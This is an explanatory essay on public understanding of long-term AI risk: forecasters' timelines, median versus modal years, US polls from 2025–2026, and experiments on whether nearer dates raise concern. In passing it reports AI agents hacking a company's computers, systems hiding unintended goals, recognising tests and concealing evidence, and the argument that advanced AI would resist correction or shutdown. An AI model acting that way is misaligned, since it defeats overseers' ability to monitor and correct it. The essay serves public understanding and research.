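# Public understanding of long-term AI risk and the role of timelines in debate

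## The separate claims inside a warning about advanced AI

Long-term AI risk is the possibility that AI systems more capable than today's will do severe and lasting damage to humanity, in the worst case ending it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, trace one strand of the idea to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could enter a cycle in which each improvement made the next one easier. By the autumn of 2026, senators, company executives and journalists were arguing about the subject, and much of the argument was about whether machines that outperform people at nearly everything would exist in 2027, a decade later or not at all. Besides a date, a warning includes claims about what the machines would do, how long it takes to prepare for them, and what anyone should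 do in the meantime.

### One warning, four claims

Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit best known for AI 2027, a scenario, with dates, of how superhuman AI might arrive. On September 30, 2026, he told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate the whole process of AI research, and guessed that there is about a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

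That is the arrival claim, the part of a warning about when a capability, in this case automated AI research, will exist. Kokotajlo expects such automation to lead to something much more powerful, but he did not give the senators a year for that, and a listener could easily assume he meant 2028.

The harm claim is about what is likely to go wrong once the capability exists, whenever that is. In July 2026 about a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kokotajlo said that companies with automated research would run swarms hundreds of times larger, and that the people nominally in charge would rely on the AIs' own explanations. Today's systems sometimes pursue goals other than the ones they were given and sometimes hide it. He feared that if far more capable systems did the same, "we may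 not notice until it is too late."

Lead time is the time needed to prepare safeguards before the capability arrives. Kokotajlo gave no figure for it in his testimony, but he implied that it is long by describing alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, as new and underdeveloped. His group had been more explicit in July, when it proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 so that the world would be ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

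The last part of a warning is the recommended action. Kokotajlo recommended much more transparency about what happens inside AI companies, and a cut in the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research and development, from around half to, for example, 10%.

A reader can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. The date in this warning, for example, changed within six weeks. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The biggest influence on their forecast was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Their account of the danger did not change,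 but their advice became stronger, and they called for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

Other people accept the danger but disagree about when it will arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of such AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some readers were overreacting, but he still concluded that the world needs more time. Estimates also vary widely within the small community that fears an AI takeover. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most of its members think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, while Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or topples the government. The scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week's *Will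 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?*, called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and expected many years, perhaps decades, in which to prepare, though he granted that it raised valid concerns.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, rejects the harm claim. Swoboda and colleagues quote an interview in which she says that, even if someone built a superintelligent system, she does not believe "that it wouldn't care about our values". Answering her would require an argument about how such a system comes to have its goals, not a new estimate of when it will arrive. Someone who agrees with Mitchell may still expect superintelligence soon and want more transparency from AI companies for other reasons.

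Some critics dispute the lead-time claim. A popular argument, which Swoboda and colleagues call "Checkpoints for Intervention", holds that people would have chances to notice trouble and step in before a catastrophe. Someone who accepts it can expect very capable AI in 2028 and believe that an uncontrolled system would be lethal, yet see no need to have every safeguard ready beforehand. The argument depends heavily on whether people would notice the trouble. Kokotajlo thinks they are becoming less able to, because AI systems increasingly recognise tests, their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing, and they are becoming skilled enough at hacking to hide evidence of what they have done.

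As for the action, senators at the hearing where Kokotajlo spoke disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. Someone can raise that objection while accepting both the date and the danger. People who issue nearly the same warning also disagree about what to do. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* includes two examples: Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that superintelligence is arriving and wants the industry to leave its "default path", and Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that incomplete evidence presents governments with a dilemma, because early action can entrench measures that do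 not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

### What is supposed to arrive, and when

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ a good deal, but many share the core idea of AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all mental work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits this into ten abilities worth 10% each and scores GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, sets a higher bar of AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects several more definitions and criticizes them as inconsistent,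 unachievable or impossible to measure. Two people who both say "AGI by 2030" may therefore disagree by years if one means a system that matches an educated adult and the other means one that beats the top expert in every field.

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. A petition against building it, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Kokotajlo gave the Senate a stricter definition, AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper.

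An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of that definition follows the philosopher Toby Ord, who includes a collapse of civilisation or a dystopia from which humanity could not recover. Swoboda and colleagues would use the term only for extinction, since that is what most people in the AI debate are discussing. A permanent dictatorship that rules by means of AI would therefore be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition but not under theirs.

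A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. Properly stated, it is a spread of probabilities over dates, and people usually compress it into a single year in one of two ways. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* defines both. The modal year is the single likeliest year of arrival. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone has arrived. The two can lie far apart, as in this invented forecast for AGI, made at the end of 2026:

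| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 11% | 33% |
| 2030 | 8% | 41% |
| 2031 | 6% | 47% |
| 2032 | 5% | 52% |
| Later, or never | 48% | |

Suppose that no single year after 2032 gets more than 4%. The modal year is then 2028, but the running total does not pass 50% until 2032, so the median falls four years after the mode. The gap comes from the long tail of later years, which are each unlikely but together hold almost half the probability. A forecaster with these views could truthfully say both "2028 is the likeliest year" and "I think there is a 78% chance that we will not have AGI by the end of 2028". Mixing the two measures can make forecasters seem to have changed their minds when they have not. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had done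 this by comparing its old modal year with a newer median.

Treating a timeline as a range of possible dates also changes which plans are sensible. For thezvi, a plan is bad if it can't be finished in time when the crucial events come in 2027, or if it has no fallback when they come later.

### From dates to a chance of catastrophe

Arrival and harm combine by multiplication. For any year T:

P(catastrophe by T) = Σ P(arrival in t) × P(catastrophe | arrival in t), summed over every year t up to T

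In words: for each year up to T, multiply the chance that the capability first arrives in that year by the chance of catastrophe if it arrives then, and add up the results. (The formula books a catastrophe under the year of the arrival that leads to it. If the damage took years to unfold, some of the total would still lie ahead in year T.) Take the invented forecast above, and suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if AGI arrives in 2027, 2028 or 2029, when safeguards are still poor, and 10% if it arrives from 2030 on. The chance of catastrophe by 2032 is then:

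0.33 × 0.20 + 0.19 × 0.10 = 0.066 + 0.019 = 0.085, or 8.5%

The arrival claim supplies the first number in each product and the harm claim the second. Lead time explains why the second number falls from 20% to 10% as the years pass. A recommended action is meant to delay arrival, to make arrival at any given date safer, or both. If Mitchell is right, the second number is close to zero in every year and so is the total, however soon AGI comes. By contrast, shifting the whole forecast back by three years lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2032 to 3.3%, but the chance rises to 5.2% by 2035. The delay postpones part of the danger and removes another part, and the removal depends entirely on the assumption that people use the time to prepare.

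News reports often give combined probabilities of this kind without the separate estimates behind them. CBS News reported that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, sees more than a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade. Someone could reach about that number by thinking that advanced AI is almost certain to arrive in that time and has a 10% chance of killing everyone, or that it has a 20% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. A critic would need quite different arguments against each position. In the same article, the MIT professor Max Tegmark put the chance of losing control "in the next few decades" far above 50% if nothing restrains the race to build superintelligent robots. His estimate therefore depends on policy, and he gives no specific year.

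### Two ways the harm could come about

A claim about how likely catastrophe is once advanced AI arrives implies a claim about how AI would cause it. The mechanism most prominent in the academic literature is loss of control over systems that pursue unintended goals. Swoboda and colleagues lay out its steps. People find it hard to specify what they want, like King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever final goal a system has, certain intermediate goals help achieve it, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping the final goal unchanged. A system that improves itself may quickly become far more intelligent than people. When they discover that it is not doing what they meant and try to correct it or shut it down, it has reason to resist, and by then it can outplan them. A critic can attack any of these steps, for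 example by doubting that trained systems have lasting goals at all, or that self-improvement would be fast. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts as loss of control both systems that actively undermine human control and cases where people passively cede it, with no clear way of getting it back. According to the same document, the evidence from current systems concerns component abilities and does not show that these systems could bring about a full loss of control.

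In deliberate misuse, an AI system does what a malicious user asks, so the danger doesn't depend on the system having unintended goals. Biological and chemical weapons cause the most concern. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used an AI system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. Language models could add to the danger by giving expert knowledge to people who lack it, while the falling price of gene synthesis makes that knowledge easier to use. A debate about misuse would center on how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do, and whether safeguards can stop someone determined to get around them. It would also need a separate timeline, because a model can help make a weapon long before it matches skilled humans at everything else. Bengio and colleagues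 report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

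## What the public believes about the danger and its timing

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, pollsters asked Americans three times in about two weeks how dangerous AI could become. Most people were worried each time. It is harder to say exactly what they feared, how soon they expected it, and how much it mattered to them compared with other issues.

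### The polls of September 2026

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which found that 73% of American adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

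Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on September 13–15. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The remaining 15% or so did not take either side.

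CBS News and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on September 16–18. Most of them worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more of them worried that people will misuse the models, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac found the same order of worries when it made people choose, with 52% more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Deliberate misuse therefore worries more people than loss of control, although loss of control is more prominent in the academic literature. Since the question about survival doesn't specify a mechanism, some of the 73% were probably thinking of a terrorist with an engineered virus rather than a machine that resists shutdown. That figure does not by itself show public support for the theory of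 runaway superintelligence.

Fear of destruction by AI differs only modestly by party. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's, and the two groups were equally likely to call destruction almost certain. The gap is wider on questions about how serious or urgent the problem is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist, taken a few days later, in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. A survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast.

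### How much depends on the question

In late March 2026 Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned, as Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. About a week later YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and invited them to tick all that applied. Only 47% ticked "concerned", fewer than the 54% who ticked "cautious". Public opinion had hardly changed in a week. A person who has to place herself on a scale from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all" will often settle on "somewhat", while the same person, given a list, may pick a milder word and move on. (Quinnipiac also interviews people by telephone, and some may not want to sound indifferent to a live interviewer.)

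Poll results on extinction vary at least as much. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll reported by Android Central, 53% of Americans said it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, only 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). An older YouGov survey of 1,110 adults, summarised by MarketingProfs, found 36% concerned about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race.

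| Source | When pollsters asked | What respondents agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune, on Politico's poll | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Android Central, on Yahoo's poll | October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
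| MarketingProfs, on YouGov's poll | November–December 2024 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Some of the spread must come from differences in dates and samples, since some polls surveyed voters and others surveyed adults, and the two highest figures come from weeks in September when people were alarmed. But much of it probably comes from the wording of the questions. To be concerned that something "could potentially" threaten survival, a person only needs to think it possible and bad. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone ought to be concerned, and could truthfully tell Quinnipiac so while telling The Argument that extinction is unlikely. "Moderate risk" is vaguer still, because respondents aren't told what probability it stands for. One person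 may call 5% moderate and another may reserve the word for 30%, so the Politico result can't be converted into a probability to compare with AI researchers' estimates.

The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain this way, since both groups of respondents were judging what was likely. One possible explanation comes from the Yahoo poll, in which 64% of respondents thought AI would likely be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, 63% that it would likely advance beyond human control, and 60% that it would likely help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change. People can consistently believe all of these, but many may say "somewhat likely" to any dramatic statement about AI, whether hopeful or terrible.

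Answers about what to do shift in the same way. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing AI development because AI is already good enough and continuing it for its benefits, and 48% chose the pause against 31%. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. When a middle option is available, most people who want restraint take it. YouGov found a similar problem in 2023 and tested three ways of asking about a pause. The original version gave respondents a reason to support a six-month pause but none to oppose it. It mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% supported the pause.

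### Questions without a date

None of the questions in the table includes a year. Quinnipiac asked about "future" systems, and Politico about a destruction that might come eventually. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2150 can both say they are very concerned, and the pollster will count them together. To share this concern, respondents need only believe that dangerous systems will arrive at some time. Most Americans believe that, as the next set of polls shows, so the answers mainly measure belief in the harm claim.

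Pollsters have seldom asked whether AI could cause a catastrophe within a set period, and the clearest example is a survey of business leaders rather than the public. In June 2023, 42% of 119 attendees at a Yale summit for chief executives said that AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years, according to Reason. The same article mentions a Reuters and Ipsos poll from a month earlier, in which 61% of 4,415 adults said that AI could threaten the future of civilization, with no time limit. The two results are not comparable, because the polls surveyed different groups and threatening civilization is less severe than destroying humanity. The 58% of executives who did not agree may also include some who see no danger and others who expect it later, for example in 2040.

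A poll question with a deadline mixes beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive with beliefs about whether it will do harm. A respondent who gives a low estimate of the risk may trust the machines or may only doubt that they will exist by the deadline. To tell which, a pollster has to ask about arrival separately.

When pollsters have asked the general public about AI's effects within a set period, they have asked about milder effects than human extinction. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adult citizens in February and March about AI's impact on the United States over the next decade, and 42% expected it to be negative while 17% expected it to be positive. Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* covers twelve human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence. For each of them, more people expected harm than benefit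 within ten years. Americans' pessimism therefore extends to the near future. But AI could make people lonelier or worse at thinking without being superintelligent, so we can learn little from these answers about when the public expects AI that could cause human extinction.

### When people expect advanced AI

The most direct evidence is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published it. The pollsters described two kinds of AI before asking about them. They described expert-level AI as working independently and performing as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI. Superhuman AI means superintelligence.

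Respondents chose when expert-level AI and superhuman AI would each exist, with options from "already exists" through several ranges of years to "more than 20 years" and "never". Very few chose "never" for either. Respondents disagreed a good deal about the dates, but they thought superhuman AI was much further away than expert-level AI. Few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

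That last answer is the most revealing, because respondents had read in the description of superhuman AI that many AI researchers believe the opposite. These researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, since the systems could speed up their own improvement. Most of the public still did not adopt that view. Kokotajlo's warning to the Senate a year later depended on a version of the researchers' view. The public and the more worried forecasters do not differ much on arrival itself, as both expect these machines to exist. They differ over how long it will take to get from a machine that can do an expert's job to one that no expert can keep up with.

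Specialists also disagree about how long the interval will be, and the public's expectation of a long one is closer to Gary Marcus's view than to Kokotajlo's. The respondents' answers therefore shouldn't be treated as a simple failure to learn what experts know. But most respondents said they had only a basic understanding or a working knowledge of AI, so their answers shouldn't be treated as a considered rejection of the arguments about self-improving machines either.

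Someone who expects expert-level AI in five years and superhuman AI in thirty has 25 years to watch the first and prepare for the second, so she can fully believe the harm claim and still see no emergency. Kokotajlo gave the Senate his forecast on the day Quinnipiac released its poll, but the 73% who were concerned about human survival neither supported nor contradicted it, because their answers didn't specify a year.

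In the same survey, 75% of respondents expected someone to develop expert-level AI, and 15% expected something to prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. The possible obstacles were government and the limits of technology. Half of the respondents thought that expert-level AI would come with minimal safeguards, although nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that it is safe.

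### Whether the worry is growing

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods are rare, because most surveys capture a single moment. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reports that 54% of Americans told Quinnipiac in May 2023 that AI would threaten humanity. The September 2026 figure of 73% is 19 points higher, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the gap does not reliably show a rise. In 2023 the alternative answer was that AI would help humanity, which 31% chose, and a person who expected great benefits along with some danger had to pick one. In 2026 the same person could answer "somewhat concerned" without denying the benefits.

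YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to about 43% that November, combining the top two answers in YouGov (2023), and to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov found that concern rose again between March 2025 and a later survey that year. Because concern fell between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024 while AI became far more capable, it may follow the amount of alarming news more closely than it follows the technology. Such news was common in the spring of 2023, when the call for a six-month pause made headlines. Familiarity may also have reduced concern, as millions of people started using chatbots and nothing terrible happened to them.

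More general attitudes have become more negative lately, though not continuously. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It was about the same in September, at 53%, after a summer in which rogue agents attacked another company's computers and people who build such agents then issued public warnings. Pew Research Center (2026) found similar stability over a longer period. In June 2025, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and in June 2026 it was 52%, a difference that could be due to sampling error. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most sharply among young adults.

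None of this rules out a jump in the fear of extinction in September 2026, since people can change their views about daily life without changing their views about human survival. The Economist's poll that month did show concern rising quickly. But Quinnipiac would need to ask its question on human survival again, with the same wording and in a quieter month, before anyone could say how much of the 73% will last.

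### Fear and priority

The strongest evidence that voters give the fear of extinction little priority comes from a survey by the magazine The Argument, which asked the same voters about extinction and their top political issues. While 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

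If 27% of voters think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI among their top two issues, then about 2% think extinction likely and do rank AI that high. They make up about 7% of the voters who expect extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, the share who put AI in their top two is between 5% and 6% (about 4% of all voters). These rates are close, though rounding means the first could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Believing that AI will probably end the human race seems to make a voter only slightly more likely, if at all, to treat AI as a leading political issue.

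In the Associated Press survey, by contrast, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and majorities said it of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. People can call every priority important when they rate them one at a time, but not when they must choose two issues from everything that troubles the country. One Quinnipiac question included a trade-off, and 86% still supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But 64% of Americans in the Associated Press survey already thought AI was developing too fast, so for most people a slowdown would be a benefit.

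In YouGov's 2023 survey, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes, 55% picked nuclear war. Few voters choose a candidate based on nuclear war either. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that some kind of technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

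One possible reading is that people agree with an alarming statement when a pollster reads it out and then forget about it. The swings between wordings support this, as does the Yahoo poll, where hopeful and dreadful predictions got nearly the same agreement. Respondents may also be using questions about extinction to express a general dislike of AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* takes the Politico result as a reminder of how deep negative feeling about AI runs, from hate to fear. If they are, part of the 63% reflects disapproval of AI companies, whose leaders 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll trusted little or not at all.

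People who say they know a lot about AI worry about it more than others do, which is the reverse of what one would expect if concern were shallow assent from people who had never thought about AI. In the YouGov survey from the end of 2024, 49% of those who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% overall. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who claimed to know a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge, and 79% of high scorers but only 48% of low scorers saw potential extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. That result is weaker than it looks, because some of the test's points were for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, which favored anyone inclined to believe the worst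 of AI. However, people who rated themselves as advanced or expert in AI were unusually likely to support unrestricted development.

Helplessness is another explanation. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press, brought up the Terminator films and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Few Americans in that survey thought either party was better at handling AI. If a voter believes that companies will build superhuman AI whatever she does, and that neither party would stop them, she has little reason to choose a candidate on that basis, however frightened she is. The Bryson Gillette results fit this explanation, since most people expected the development that they wanted to restrain. But there is no survey that asks frightened people whether they think anything can be done and then compares how those who do and those who don't rank the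 issue. The large majorities for safety standards don't show whether people feel helpless, because a person can favour a rule without expecting it to pass.

Theusch's first concern, though, was losing his job to self-driving trucks. His answer fits a third reading, that people do fear the danger but put more immediate fears first. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how badly Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court ended it. In a small parallel, voters in The Argument's own survey opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

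Views on jobs show the same gap between what people expect in general and what they worry about for themselves. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Job loss is easy to imagine, so if most workers don't worry about it for themselves, it would be surprising if they saw extinction as a personal threat. By contrast, Americans opposed a new AI data center in their own community, where it may raise their electricity bills, by 65% to 24%. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use.

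Of the three readings, a real but distant concern explains the most, though shallow assent probably accounts for much of why the headline figures are so high. It explains why majorities in both parties accept that AI could be lethal, why most people want it slowed, and why almost nobody votes on it. But voters who think extinction likely may rank AI low either because the idea feels unreal to them or because they expect extinction long after their own lifetimes, in which case the low ranking is consistent with their belief. The Argument's result fits both explanations. A pollster could separate them by asking the same people when they expect superhuman AI, how likely they think a catastrophe is once it exists, and which issues decide their vote. If those who expect superhuman AI within five years ranked the issue no higher than those who expect it in fifty, expected timing would not explain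 the low ranking.

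## What changes when people are told a date or given an argument

A poll can show whether people who expect superhuman AI soon are more worried than others, but not whether the expectation causes the worry, because these people may also differ in age, education and how much they read about AI. To isolate the effect of a date, researchers have to randomly assign which date each person is told. Political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University did this in March 2024. They asked about lost jobs, not extinction, but their experiment is directly relevant to whether a nearer date makes a warning about AI more effective.

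### The same threat with three dates

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The text gave the arrival date of this "transformative AI" as 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group got no timeline. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, said how confident they were, rated their worry about job loss, and said which government responses they would support.

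Shorter timelines did not generally increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for job retraining, according to the article's abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). People who read the forecasts expected automation somewhat earlier, but Menon and Zhang did not consider the change large enough to be meaningful.

According to the abstract, shorter timelines did not generally increase concern about job loss, but the three dated groups taken together were more concerned about technological unemployment than the group without a date. UC Merced's news article is less clear. It first says that shorter timelines made respondents slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, and later that only the 2060 group became significantly more worried.

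These results are consistent with each text raising worry by about the same small amount. If the four groups each had about 610 people, a difference between two of them would have to reach about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant (the standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). Combining the three dated groups lowers that threshold to about 0.09. If every text raised worry by 0.10 standard deviations, the combined result would probably be significant, while the result for any single group might or might not be, by chance. The 2060 result is therefore poor evidence that a distant date frightens people more than a near one. Evidence for that would be a significant difference between the 2060 and 2026 groups, not only between the 2060 group and the people who got no date.

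Comparing the dated groups with each other isolates the effect of the date, since they all read about the same threat. Comparing them with the fourth group mixes that effect with the effect of reading that AI may replace nurses and clerks. The small overall rise in worry may well come entirely from the threat itself. The failure to change policy views was not surprising, because Zhang had reported the same result in a 2022 study subtitled "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences".

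### Why a nearer date should have mattered

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and close ones concretely. An event counts as distant if it is far away in time or space, happens to someone unlike oneself, or is unlikely. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, give the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

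On this account, a worker who hears that AI will replace her in 2060 should think of something vague, such as a changing economy, and one who hears 2026 should think of next year's rent. In the simplest version of the prediction, the more concrete thought increases worry, which then increases support for government action. Neither worry nor policy support rose as the date got closer, even though the dates spanned 34 years, and this counts against the simplest version as a whole. But Menon and Zhang measured only the end of the sequence, so we cannot tell from their data which step failed.

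Other evidence makes the first step look doubtful. Calderon and colleagues organised a replication in 27 countries and regions with 11,775 participants, of whom 2,941 took part in the experiment on time. Participants in this experiment imagined events in the near or distant future and chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of actions. The effect of time was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 study. With the original effect, a random person from the distant group would think more abstractly than a random person from the near group about 74% of the time. With the replicated effect, the figure is about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The effects of distance in space and of likelihood were no larger.

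Defenders of the theory object that many participants in the replication were not paying attention. Inattention would shrink a real effect, but if inattentive people show no effect at all, around nine in ten participants would have had to be inattentive to reduce it from 0.92 to 0.08. A fairer criticism is that the participants, whose average age was under 22, may not represent everyone who hears a warning about AI.

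People can come to feel close to a risk in other ways. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had participants write a story about their own lives under a future policy, with a language model suggesting the next few words. In one experiment (1,007 people), some wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In another (894 people), some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. Other participants read an expert's story about the same issue, or used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

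In both experiments, writing about oneself made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. It also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, but raised support for science funding by only 0.16. The increase for science funding was not significant when compared with unrelated writing. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger effect on support for protecting satellites because that issue is less divisive. They also changed the policy questions between the experiments, which may explain part of the difference. In both experiments, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew less about the issue.

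In both experiments, participants worked out, step by step, how a failure elsewhere would affect their own appointments and journeys. Neither experiment was about AI risk or varied a date, and the exercise was closer to explaining how harm happens than to claiming when it will arrive. It fairly reliably made the risk feel close, but that feeling changed what people wanted done about the risk in one experiment and hardly at all in the other.

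### Whether the near dates were believable

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 date may have raised worry because it seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. In March 2024, an office worker who had watched a chatbot make up references might have found a 2026 date too absurd to worry about.

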